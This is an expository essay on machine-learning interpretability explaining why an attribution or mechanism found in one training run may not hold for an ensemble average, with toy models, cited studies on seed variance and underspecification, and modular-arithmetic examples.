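# Why an explanation of one trained neural network may not describe the average of an ensemble

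## One training run is explained, but the average of many is used

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, a program starts with random weights, compares the network's outputs with the right answers on a set of examples, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this thousands of times. One complete training, from random starting weights to final weights, is called a training run. Because the starting weights are random, a second run on the same examples produces a different network, usually one that scores about as well as the first.

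People often train several networks and average their outputs to get more accurate predictions. Interpretability research, which studies how a network arrives at its predictions, usually examines only one network. If a system averages several networks but only one of them has been explained, the explanation may not hold for the average. Whether it does depends on what the training runs have in common, which can't be determined from equal scores alone.

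### What differs between runs, and why people average them

The random choices in a training run come from a number generator, and one number, the seed, fixes everything the generator produces. According to *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022), the seed typically sets the starting weights. It may also set the order of the training examples and determine which units are switched off under dropout, a common technique that disables randomly chosen units at each training step. Programs that train image classifiers usually flip and shift the pictures at random as well.

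No single one of these sources is solely responsible for the differences between runs. Jordan (2023), in *Calibrated Chaos*, trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny images in ten classes, and gave each source of chance its own seed. In short runs, each source contributed a share of the variation. In runs of 64 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), varying the starting weights alone gave test accuracy a standard deviation of 0.158%, against 0.160% when everything varied. Jordan then held every seed fixed and multiplied one starting weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks with entirely different seeds. An earlier paper, *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, had also found that all the sources have similar effects. Training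 amplifies even tiny differences, so controlling one source does not make runs agree.

An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks, called its members, into one prediction. The members are trained separately on the same task. Some ensembles take a majority vote, but more often they use the ensemble average, which is the mean of the members' outputs on the same input.

The main reason to average networks is to lower error. Suppose two members give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The averaged probability is 0.7, and its squared error is 0.09. For this error measure, the gain always equals the variance of the members' probabilities, here 0.04. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Agree to Disagree*, object that this explains little, because the members' average loss has no practical meaning and what matters is whether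 the ensemble beats its best member. The average loss does have a practical meaning, since it is what a person who trains one network should expect, but the comparison with the best member is fair. The ensemble cannot beat its best member on a single input, because some member always does at least as well, as the 0.9 member does here, but it can over a whole test set. Wang and Wang trained 100 networks for each of 30 combinations of design and dataset. In the case they show in most detail, the members' predictions on a given image varied widely, but the overall spread of predictions across 10,000 images was nearly the same for each member. The members are equally good but make mistakes on different images, which is when averaging helps. In one of Jordan's set-ups, single runs averaged 87.5% accuracy and a large ensemble of them reached 91.2%.

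Ensembles also provide a measure of uncertainty. Jordan explains that among test images that 30 to 40% of runs label "dog", roughly 30 to 40% really are dogs, so the share of members that choose a label estimates the chance that the label is right. Both benefits depend on differences among the members. If the networks were identical, an explanation of one would apply to the whole ensemble, but there would be no reason to build it.

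### Why inspection usually stops at one run

Researchers explain a single run partly because training more copies takes time and money, and each copy has to be analysed from scratch. Another reason is that methods that trace a calculation through particular units assume one set of units, and unit 17 in one run may not do the same job as unit 17 in another.

Habit is another reason researchers explain a single run. Bethard sorted 85 language-processing papers that mentioned both neural networks and random seeds, and found that 24 used a single fixed seed and 13 built ensembles. The count covers all uses of seeds, not explanations specifically, and Bethard suspects that single-seed work is even more common in papers that never mention a seed.

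A single-run explanation comes from inspecting only one trained network, and it can take several forms. An input attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. A mechanism describes the steps in the network's units and weights that produce the output. An explanation by training examples lists the examples that pushed the prediction one way or the other. These three can change to different degrees from one training run to another, as a very small model can show.

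### Two inputs that were always equal

Suppose a model computes w1·x1 + w2·x2 from two inputs, x1 and x2, that are equal in every training example. The right answer is twice their common value, so (3, 3) should give 6. On the training data only the sum of the weights matters, so any pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits perfectly, such as (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) or (50, −48).

The final pair of weights depends on the starting pair. Because the two inputs are always equal, each training step changes both weights by the same amount. Training therefore brings their sum to 2 but leaves their difference unchanged. Run A starts from (1, −1) and ends at (2, 0), so it learns 2·x1. Run B starts from (−1, 1) and ends at (0, 2), so it learns 2·x2. The average of the two is x1 + x2.

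| | Run A | Run B | Ensemble average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 2·x1 | 2·x2 | x1 + x2 |
| Output on (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Output on (1, −1) | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| "Only x1 matters" | true | false | false |

No test on data like the training data can tell the three columns apart. On the new input (1, −1) they come apart completely.

An input attribution for A gives everything to x1, and one for B gives everything to x2. The mechanisms also differ, because each model uses a different weight. Averaging the two attributions would give the right answer for the ensemble here, because the model is linear. Explaining by training examples, however, gives the same result for A and B on the input (1, −1). The output there is w1 − w2, which training does not change, so the correct list of responsible training examples is empty. A, for example, outputs 2 on this input both before and after training.

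The example slightly exaggerates how much linear models vary between runs. A small penalty on large weights, which is standard practice, would shrink the difference and bring both runs close to (1, 1). Jordan found that the accuracy of a linear model with such a penalty varied by less than 0.01% between runs on CIFAR-10. Neural networks still vary between runs with this penalty.

People who ask why a system gave some output may be asking what this run computes, what the average computes, or what the data support. In the toy model, these questions have different answers: run A computes 2·x1, the average computes x1 + x2, and the data support only the conclusion that the weights sum to 2. The data contain nothing about (1, −1), so the ensemble's 0 there is no better founded than A's 2, although the average is easily mistaken for the truth that the single runs miss. The only sign that the prediction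 is a guess is the gap of 4 between the members, which the average by itself does not show.

Suppose one group of analysts inspects run A and another inspects run B. The first reports that the output depends on x1 alone, and the second that it depends on x2 alone. Both are right about the run they inspected, but they contradict each other if they claim to describe "the model". Neither group has described the average in use, which depends on both inputs equally. More careful work on either run would not help, because neither group has made a mistake.

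### Would every run learn the same thing?

The two groups would have no reason to disagree if all runs arrived at the same solution, and there is a hypothesis to that effect, called universality. The essay *Zoom In*, published on the site Distill, claims that analogous features and circuits (small sets of connected features inside a network) form across models and tasks.

Strong universality is the claim that networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and mechanisms. Weak universality is the claim that they share only general principles, while the details differ between runs. Only the weak form holds in the toy model, because both runs find an input that carries the common value and double it, but they use different inputs.

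If the strong form holds for a task, the members of an ensemble compute alike even on unfamiliar inputs, so their average does what each of them does and inspecting one is enough. If only the weak form holds, an analyst who has studied A knows what kind of thing B does but still cannot predict the average's output on (1, −1). Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, report mixed evidence of this kind from small networks trained on algebra. They could characterise the whole family of circuits that the networks learn, but which of those circuits a given network learned was arbitrary.

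### Equal scores, different networks

The input (1, −1) never occurs, but how a model behaves there can still affect its attributions. To find out what x1 alone contributes, an attribution method changes x1 and holds x2 fixed, which produces an input unlike anything in training. The attribution then depends on how the model behaves where the data did not constrain it. *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, a blog post by surajsrinivas, points out that two models can agree on infinitely many inputs while their gradients (how the output responds to a small change in each input) diverge. A reader objected that attribution methods often measure how a model behaves on inputs that nobody cares about, which is true, but is a reason to doubt the attributions.

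*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives a real counterpart of the two equal inputs. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait from a weighted sum of genetic variants, and many variants occur together so regularly that one column of the data nearly duplicates another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection of variants, one from every cluster of near-duplicates. The scores did about equally well on held-out people from the mostly British training population. Their quality varied far more on a "non-British" group, and a score's success in the first group hardly predicted its success in the second (a rank correlation of 0.135).

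They call the general condition underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and changed only the random seed. Accuracy on the ImageNet test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On average, two copies disagreed on 16% of those images and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows objects in deliberately varied settings. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation of accuracy was 2.4 points.

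In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, a language model, and fine-tuned each 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting predictors matched human ratings about equally well. The researchers then measured how strongly each predictor associated occupations with gender, by comparing sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking". The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 in some predictors to 0.7 in others. Someone who inspected one predictor might report that "the model relies on gender stereotypes", but how far that is true depends on the random seed.

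D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which a bad cue predicts the label in the training data. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. Because the marks were correlated with cancer in the training images, any well-trained run should use them, and an analyst who finds the cue in one run has good reason to expect it in the average. That inference is unreliable when several cues predict the label equally well in the training data, and an analyst cannot tell from one run which situation applies.

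All of this evidence concerns outputs. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) compared internal representations, the patterns of activity by which a network encodes an input between its first and last layers. For each design, they trained ten networks that differed only in their starting weights. They measured the distance between each network's representations of every pair among 1,000 test images, which gave a table of about half a million distances per network. They then calculated how much of the variance in one network's table was shared with another's. In the first layer, the tables were almost the same. In the last layer of their main design, the shared variance was only 44%, although the ten networks all scored between 84.4% and 85.9%. In two other designs, the lowest values for shared variance were 71% and 62%.

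The size of the effect depends on how distance is measured. With Euclidean distance instead of correlation distance, the 44% becomes 74%. When Mehrer and colleagues compared only the centres of the ten classes, shared variance in that last layer was 88%, so the networks arranged the classes similarly and differed more in where they placed individual pictures within a class. If that pattern is general, an explanation of how one run separates cats from trucks is more likely to hold for the ensemble than an explanation of how it classifies one photograph. Mehrer and colleagues advised neuroscientists, who often use a single network as a model of the brain, to study networks in groups, as they would experimental participants.

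### What "harmless" refers to

*Calibrated Chaos* calls the variance between runs harmless and inevitable in its subtitle. This claim is compatible with the last few paragraphs, though it seems to contradict them, and the evidence for it is strong. Jordan trained about 350,000 networks, including 60,000 at each of four training lengths on CIFAR-10. At 64 epochs, the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart in test accuracy, and the standard deviation was 0.15%. To check whether the higher-scoring networks were really better, Jordan split the test set in half. The quarter of runs that scored best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02%, so almost all of their advantage on the first half was luck with those particular images.

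Each image behaves much like a biased coin that every run tosses afresh. One test image came out right in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If the two were independent, both would come out right in 21.97% of runs, and the observed figure was 21.84%. This gives a way to estimate how much the runs differ in true accuracy, on the whole population of images that the test set samples. One subtracts the scatter that the coins alone would produce:

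variance of true accuracy ≈ variance of test accuracy − (1/n²) · Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Here n is the number of test images and pᵢ is the share of runs that classify image i correctly. The exact formula multiplies the right-hand side by n/(n − 1). The resulting standard deviation is 0.033%, and for 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet it is 0.034%.

Disagreement between runs is inevitable if the runs make errors and their votes are well calibrated, meaning that the share of runs choosing a label matches how often that label is correct. Suppose every run made the same predictions. All of them would call certain pictures dogs, and unless the networks were perfect, some of those pictures would show something else. The runs would then vote unanimously for "dog" on a set of pictures where that label was correct less than 100% of the time, so their votes would not be well calibrated.

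"Harmless" here means that a person who trains one network gets about the same accuracy whichever seed comes up. Jordan did not measure explanations, and equal accuracy does not imply equal explanations. In the toy model, an extreme case, A and B are equally accurate on data like the training data, but their attributions are opposite. Jordan also states limits to the claim about accuracy. On ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, the standard deviation of true accuracy across the same ImageNet runs was 0.257%, more than seven times the figure for the ordinary test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023), the later version of the paper, drops "harmless" from the title and makes exceptions for shifted test data and for unstable training, such as fine-tuning the larger BERT model.

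In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) examine the common practice of comparing a language model before and after further training and crediting the training with any internal changes. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on example answers, and repeated the run with new seeds. They compared the networks using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. They recorded which features in an earlier layer were active together with which features in a later one, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. On a scale where 0 means identical sets of links and 1 means no overlap, the network differed by 0.057 to 0.061 before and after fine-tuning. Two fine-tuned networks that differed only in seed were already 0.034 to 0.038 apart.

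That effect is real, but changing the seed alone produces a difference more than half as large. The evidence was weaker for a second method, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. After 29 steps, only one of its four runs had moved further from the starting model than the reruns were from one another. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the links are mechanisms, and they compare runs without averaging them. They also prove a limit on checking any explanation against reruns. If the starting model counts as one more rerun under the null hypothesis, any of the k + 1 networks could have been the odd one out by chance, so k reruns cannot give a p-value below 1/(k + 1), however large the difference. With their four reruns, the lowest possible p-value is 1/5.

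## What averaging and voting do to an explanation

For the toy model with two equal inputs, averaging the two runs' attributions gave the correct attribution for the ensemble. The models there were linear, but the result doesn't require linear models. It holds for networks of any complexity, provided that the attribution method is linear in the function it explains. If A(f) stands for the attributions that a method gives to a function f on some input, linearity means that for any functions f and g and any numbers a and b,

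A(a·f + b·g) = a·A(f) + b·A(g)

When a and b are both 1/2, the attribution of the average of two networks equals the average of their attributions. The same holds for an ensemble of any size. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), the paper that introduced integrated gradients, lists linearity among the properties an attribution method should have.

### Which methods obey the rule

The simplest attribution is the gradient itself, which obeys the rule because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives.

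Integrated gradients start from a baseline input x′, often all zeros, and follow a straight line to the actual input x, adding up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ(f) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The formula uses f only through its derivative, and both the integral and the multiplication preserve sums. For example, suppose one member computes x1·x2 and another computes x1², with the input (2, 3) and a baseline of zeros. Their attributions are (3, 3) and (4, 0), which average to (3.5, 1.5). Applying the formula to the averaged function gives the same result.

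Shapley values come from game theory. They rest on a value function v(S), usually the model's expected output when the features in the set S keep their actual values and the others vary at random. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ(f) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. An expected value is linear in f, so the whole expression is too. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) uses this property to explain ensembles whose output is a weighted sum of their members' outputs. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) extends linearity from single features to interactions between pairs of features.

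The rule also requires the analyst to use the same baseline, path and distribution for the missing features for every member. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) states this condition for a method that replaces the straight line with a path along the causal relations between features. Linearity then holds only if the members share one causal graph and the same input-output relations within it. According to the paper, an ensemble trained on one dataset satisfies the condition automatically, because the graph is a property of the data. That is true if the analyst determines the graph and its relations once, but the equality would no longer hold if the analyst estimated them separately for each member.

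### One run as one draw

The rule also gives the typical error of a single-run attribution. Let a₁, …, a_K be the attributions that one feature receives in the K members of an ensemble, and let ā be their mean, which by linearity is the attribution of the ensemble average. If the members are independent runs of the same procedure, their attributions are independent draws from one distribution. Calling its variance σ²,

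Var(a₁ − ā) = σ² · (1 − 1/K)

A single run's attribution matches the ensemble's on average, but in an ensemble of ten, the variance of its error is 90% of the full variance between runs. Increasing the number of members, K, makes the ensemble's attribution more stable but does not bring a single run's attribution any closer to the average over runs.

Inspecting m of the K members and averaging their attributions reduces the variance of the error to σ²(1/m − 1/K). In an ensemble of ten, inspecting three members instead of one reduces the typical error from 0.95σ to 0.48σ. Analysts have to measure σ for each task, and it is large for some credit and image classifiers.

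### Where the rule breaks

The equality fails when a non-linear step comes between the quantity explained and the quantity averaged. This often happens when analysts explain logits, the raw scores that a network gives to classes before it turns them into probabilities, but the ensemble averages the probabilities.

Suppose an ensemble averages the probabilities of two members, A and B, that answer a yes-or-no question. A's logit for "yes" is 2·x1, B's is x2, and the input is (3, 0). A gives "yes" a probability of 0.998 and B gives it 0.5. The gradients of the two logits are (2, 0) and (0, 1), which average to (1, 0.5), so x1 seems to matter twice as much as x2. But the gradient of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of its logit. That factor is about 0.0025 for A and 0.25 for B, so the gradient of the averaged probability is about (0.0025, 0.125). For the ensemble, x2 matters about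 50 times as much as x1, because A's probability is so close to 1 that a small change in x1 barely changes it. Explaining each member's probability instead of its logit, then averaging the explanations, avoids this error.

This remedy does not work for majority votes. Suppose three members vote on two inputs, x1 and x2, that are each 0 or 1. Two members vote for the value of x1, and the third votes for the value of x2, so the outcome always equals x1. On the input (1, 1), with missing features set to 0, the outcome's Shapley values are (1, 0). The members' Shapley values are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average to (2/3, 1/3). This average correctly explains the share of votes for "1", but not which value wins.

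*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) recommends linearity for "ensemble voting models". This is sound if the ensemble adds up weighted scores and the analyst explains the total, but it does not cover the decision made from that total. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) averages the members' attributions toward the class that wins the majority vote. The result describes the members' average support for that class, not the vote itself.

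Even when the attribution method is linear, an analyst can break the rule by summarising attributions before averaging them. If one member of a two-member ensemble gives a feature +1 and the other gives it −1, the ensemble's attribution is 0. An analyst who drops the signs before averaging gets 1 and wrongly reports the feature as influential. Rankings have the same problem. Suppose the two members give features x1, x2 and x3 the attributions (5, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 5). The first member's top feature is x1 and the second's is x3, but the average is (2.5, 4, 2.5), so the ensemble's top feature is x2. An analyst who kept only each member's top feature could not recover this. Signs, rankings and top-k lists are safe to compute only after averaging.

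*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) encounters a related problem when giving each feature a range of attributions. SHAP is a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values. Ordinary SHAP attributions for an ensemble of decision trees add up tree by tree. But when the method looks for the worst case in each tree separately, it can combine branches that no single input could follow. The resulting range contains the correct one but may be too wide.

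### Importance measured by error

Some methods score a feature by how much it reduces a model's error rather than by how it changes the output. Error measures such as squared error are not linear in the prediction, so averaging the members' scores is not the same as scoring the ensemble.

*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) compares averaging the members' explanations with explaining the ensemble itself. One of its measures, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), is the error of a model trained without a feature minus the error of the model trained with it. Suppose member A predicts the right answer plus e and member B predicts the right answer minus e, where e is an irrelevant feature that is +1 or −1 at random. Without e, both would be exactly right, so each member's squared error is 1 with the feature and 0 without it. The feature's LOCO score is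 therefore −1 for each member, and the average of the two scores is also −1. The ensemble's averaged prediction is exactly right with or without e, so the feature's LOCO score for the ensemble is 0, which is also its true importance.

Paillard and colleagues derive a formula for the size of this advantage. For squared error and B members whose outputs have correlation ρ,

error of the ensemble's importance ≈ error of the averaged importances × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/B)

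In the example, ρ is −1 and B is 2, so the factor is 0. With ten members and a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.55. The formula leaves out the noise from a finite test set. It also holds only if the models' systematic error is the same with and without the feature, which is only roughly true of real models.

Their largest application used data from 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a medical research database. Ten tree-based models predicted body mass index from proteins in the blood. The ensemble explained 62% of the variance, compared with an average of 54% for single models. Its LOCO scores identified two proteins as important, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, which biologists already connect with insulin and body fat. When the researchers averaged the members' scores instead, the error bars for these proteins largely overlapped zero. Scoring the ensemble rather than averaging the members' scores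 made much less difference for conditional feature importance, which replaces a feature's values with plausible alternatives and keeps the model fixed.

Paillard and colleagues wanted to know which proteins matter in the population, and the ensemble is the better tool for that. Someone who wants to know what the ensemble itself relies on has a stronger reason to score the ensemble directly, since the averaged scores describe its members.

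### Why the insides do not average

An ensemble can average its members' outputs because each output means the same thing in every member, such as the probability of "dog", but hidden units have no such shared meaning.

The function relu(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and many networks apply it in every hidden unit. A network with two such units can reproduce its input, since x = relu(x) − relu(−x). Suppose training run A learns these two units in this order, and run B learns them in the opposite order.

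| | Unit 1 (weight in, weight out) | Unit 2 (weight in, weight out) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | x |
| Run B | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | x |
| Weights averaged unit by unit | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The average of A's and B's outputs is x, but averaging their weights gives a network that always outputs 0. Averaging the units' activity also loses information. Each unit's average activity is |x|/2, so the inputs 3 and −3 give the same averages. An input attribution that depends only on the function is the same for A and B, and only the description of their internals differs.

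This happens in real networks because the order of hidden units is arbitrary. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) describe this symmetry in *Git Re-Basin*. If W and b are the weights and biases feeding a hidden layer, V is the weights leading out of it, and P is any reordering of its units, then replacing W with PW, b with Pb and V with VPᵀ leaves the network's function unchanged. They count about 10^3,498 such reorderings for a simple network with three layers of 512 units. The random seed alone determines which one a training run arrives at. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) notes similar symmetries in the channels of image networks and in the attention heads of transformers, the design behind most language models.

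Ainsworth and colleagues tried to undo the shuffling by reordering one network's units to match the other's. One of their methods finds the one-to-one pairing of units whose activities on the training data agree best. Another pairs units by their weights. After matching, they could blend the weights of two independently trained CIFAR-10 image classifiers in any proportion without raising the error measure used for training. On ImageNet, blending still did damage after matching, but much less than without it.

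An analyst who has studied unit 17 in run A can use matching to make a reasonable guess about which unit to look at in run B. Matching doesn't guarantee that the two units have the same function, because it always returns a best pairing, even when no good one exists.

Averaging matched weights also does not reproduce the ensemble average. A single unit with weight 1 in and 1 out computes x for positive x, and so does a unit with weight 2 in and 1/2 out. The average of their outputs is therefore x, but their averaged weights, 1.5 and 0.75, give 1.125·x. Reordering cannot fix this because there is only one unit to match in each network. Ainsworth and colleagues mention this kind of rescaling as a further symmetry, whose importance remains unclear.

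### The ensemble as one large network

An ensemble that averages its members' outputs is one wide network with its own internals. The members are parallel blocks that receive the same input and have no connections between them until the final averaging step. For runs A and B above, the combined network has four hidden units, and each outgoing weight is half its original size.

A complete mechanistic explanation of the ensemble must therefore explain each member and the step that combines their outputs. If several members work in the same way, an analyst can shorten the explanation, but only after checking each of those members.

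An explanation of a single run correctly describes one member of the ensemble, but some of its claims are more likely than others to hold for the whole ensemble. "There is a unit that responds to wheels" remains true because the ensemble still contains that unit. "The model ignores x2" may be false of the ensemble, as in the toy model. Even "the output depends on x1" can be false of the ensemble. In the invented LOCO case, each member's output depends on e, but the two effects cancel exactly in the average.

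One could also train a single new network to reproduce the ensemble's outputs and explain that network, but its internals are not the ensemble's.

### How hard a vote is to explain

Even with full access to every member, computing an explanation of the ensemble may take too long. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied this cost with the tools of complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the required work grows with their size. They considered ensembles that decide by majority or weighted vote and five kinds of explanation for a single decision:

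- Checking a sufficient reason: does fixing a given set of features guarantee the decision, whatever the other features are?
- Minimum sufficient reason: is there such a set with at most d features?
- Minimum change: can changing at most d features alter the decision?
- Counting completions: if a given set of features stays fixed, what share of all possible values for the others keeps the decision?
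- Shapley values, with the features assumed to be independent.

Their definition of computational interpretability compares two classes of models on one of these questions. The first class of models is strictly more interpretable than the second if the question belongs to one complexity class for the first and is hard for a strictly larger complexity class for the second. The definition measures only computing time, not whether a person would understand the answer.

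In the table of their results, "fast" means that the work grows only as a power of the problem's size. The other entries name classes of problems for which researchers know no fast method and believe none exists. Roughly, NP problems involve searching for a solution that is easy to check, and coNP problems involve showing that no such solution exists. Σ₂ᵖ problems add a further layer of search, and #P problems involve counting solutions.

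| | One decision tree | Vote of trees | One linear classifier | Vote of linear classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | fast | coNP-complete | fast | coNP-complete |
| Minimum change | fast | NP-complete | fast | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
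| Shapley values | fast | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

Votes are hard to explain because simple voters can together express complicated logic. For example, five small models can exactly compute any rule of the form "yes if condition 1 or condition 2 or condition 3 holds", where each condition requires certain features to have certain values. Three of the models each vote yes when their own condition holds, and the other two always vote yes. If any condition holds, at least three of the five vote yes, and otherwise only two do. The same construction works for any number of conditions, and mathematicians already know that questions about such rules are hard. Bassan and colleagues show that the questions stay hard even when every member has a small fixed size.

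For linear classifiers, two members are enough. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a target T. Each feature switches one number on or off, and s is the sum of the numbers that are on. The first classifier votes yes if T − ½ − s is positive, and the second votes yes if s − T − ½ is positive. If s is below T, only the first votes yes, and if s is above T, only the second does. Both cases are ties, which count as yes, so the ensemble's answer is no only when s equals T and both members vote no. For example, with the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and a target of 9, the answer is yes for every combination except 3 and 6.

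To check that the decision is "yes" whatever the features are, we therefore have to check that no combination of the numbers reaches the target. No known method does that quickly for every long list of large numbers. The minimum-change question is also hard with two linear classifiers, and the proof that finding minimum sufficient reasons is hard uses five. Counting completions and computing Shapley values are hard even for a single linear classifier.

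The hardness in this proof comes from the order of the steps. Each classifier turns its score into a yes or a no before the ensemble combines them. If the ensemble added the raw scores instead, the sum would be

(T − ½ − s) + (s − T − ½) = −1

for every input. The answer would always be "no", and no feature would matter. More generally, a sum of linear scores is itself a linear score, so thresholding the total gives one linear classifier, for which the first three questions in the table are easy. Bassan and colleagues extend their results to soft voting, in which members output probabilities. That extension is plausible for linear models that convert their scores to probabilities first, since a steep enough conversion is almost a vote, but it cannot apply to raw linear scores that the ensemble simply adds.

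The Shapley row shows the same effect for trees. Shapley values for one tree are fast to compute if the features are assumed to be independent. By linearity, the values for the average output of 500 trees are the averages of the values for each tree, so they are also fast to compute. The #P-hard entry applies to the decision after the vote. An analyst can avoid that problem by accepting an explanation of the average score instead of the decision.

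Explanations are easier to compute for a vote of a few trees than for a vote of a few linear classifiers. A tree sorts inputs into a limited number of end points, or leaves, so k trees with m leaves each allow at most mᵏ combinations of leaves. Two trees with 100 leaves each give at most 10,000 combinations, which a computer can check one by one, while ten such trees give up to 10²⁰. For any fixed number of trees, four of the five questions can therefore be answered in time that grows only as a power of the trees' size. The exception is finding the minimum sufficient reason, which is hard even for one tree. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are preferable to many shallow ones if explanations matter.

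For neural networks, they find no gap in difficulty between one model and an ensemble on any of the five questions. An ensemble of networks can be built as a single network with parallel blocks, and building it takes little computation, so explaining it cannot belong to a harder complexity class. This does not make ensembles easy to explain, because all five questions are already hard for a single network in the worst case. The result also concerns the difficulty of explaining the combined network, so it does not support explaining one member and applying the answer to the rest.

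## Networks that learn modular arithmetic

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 5 = 3. Researchers have trained many small networks on this task and worked out how they compute their answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still cites these networks as the most complete demonstration of a tool that tracks how a known mechanism grows during training. Because each network's mechanism is almost completely known, researchers can calculate what the average of several networks does and compare it with the explanation of one.

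### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised these pairs, but it took about 10,000 passes through the data to get nearly all the unseen pairs right, a delayed jump in accuracy that researchers call grokking.

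The finished network represents each number as an angle. For a frequency k, which is a whole number, the angle for a is 2πka/p. The network then works in three steps:

1. It looks up the cosine and sine of the angles for a and b.
2. It combines them with identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y, which gives the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b.
3. For every candidate answer c, it rotates back by the angle for c, which gives cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

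The last expression equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other c. One frequency leaves near-ties, however. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost exactly one full turn of 113. With k = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.990, so adding the two frequencies separates it clearly from the right one. The network adds several frequencies, each with its own weight αₖ:

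score of c = Σ αₖ · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

In the main run, the network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A formula based on these frequencies accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's logits, and the test loss fell when Nanda and colleagues replaced the real logits with the formula's values. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

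Four more runs, which differed only in their seeds, used the same method with three or four frequencies each. No two of the five runs had the same set of frequencies.

### Three runs modulo 7

Nanda and colleagues explained their runs one at a time. The calculations of averages in the rest of this section are new and unpublished. The calculations treat each run's scores as an exact sum of equally weighted cosines, and they average logits.

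The smallest useful case is p = 7 with one frequency per run. Real networks rarely rely on a single frequency, but this case makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Only the frequencies k = 1, 2 and 3 are distinct, because k and 7 − k give the same cosine. Let d be the distance between a candidate answer and the right one.

| | d = 0 | d = ±1 | d = ±2 | d = ±3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run with k = 1 | 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 |
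| Run with k = 2 | 1 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 |
| Run with k = 3 | 1 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 |
| Average | 1 | −1/6 | −1/6 | −1/6 |

For 2 + 3, all three runs answer 5, but they differ in which wrong answers score highest. These are 4 and 6 in the first run, 1 and 2 in the run with k = 2, and 0 and 3 in the run with k = 3. An analyst who understands one run can correctly predict its two highest-scoring wrong answers, but the prediction fails for the average, in which all six wrong answers are exactly tied.

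The analysts would also underestimate how robust the ensemble's answer is. The right answer leads the runner-up by 0.377 in each run, but it leads every wrong answer by 1.167 in the average. A disturbance large enough to make one run answer 4 instead of 5 could leave the ensemble's answer unchanged.

Averaging probabilities instead of logits also leaves no runner-up, because all the wrong distances still have the same average. Each one receives the same three values, one from each run, both before and after the scores are converted to probabilities.

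### From 7 to 113

The cancellation works for any odd prime p. The p points at angles 2πkd/p, for k from 0 to p − 1, are evenly spaced around a circle when d is not 0, so their cosines add up to 0. Leaving out k = 0, which contributes 1, and counting each pair k and p − k once gives

Σ cos(2πkd/p) = −1/2, with k running from 1 to (p − 1)/2

For p = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, so a frequency picked at random gives each wrong answer an average score of −1/112. If each run uses five frequencies and all frequencies are equally likely, the average over all possible runs gives the right answer a score of 5 and every wrong answer a score of −5/112, or about −0.045.

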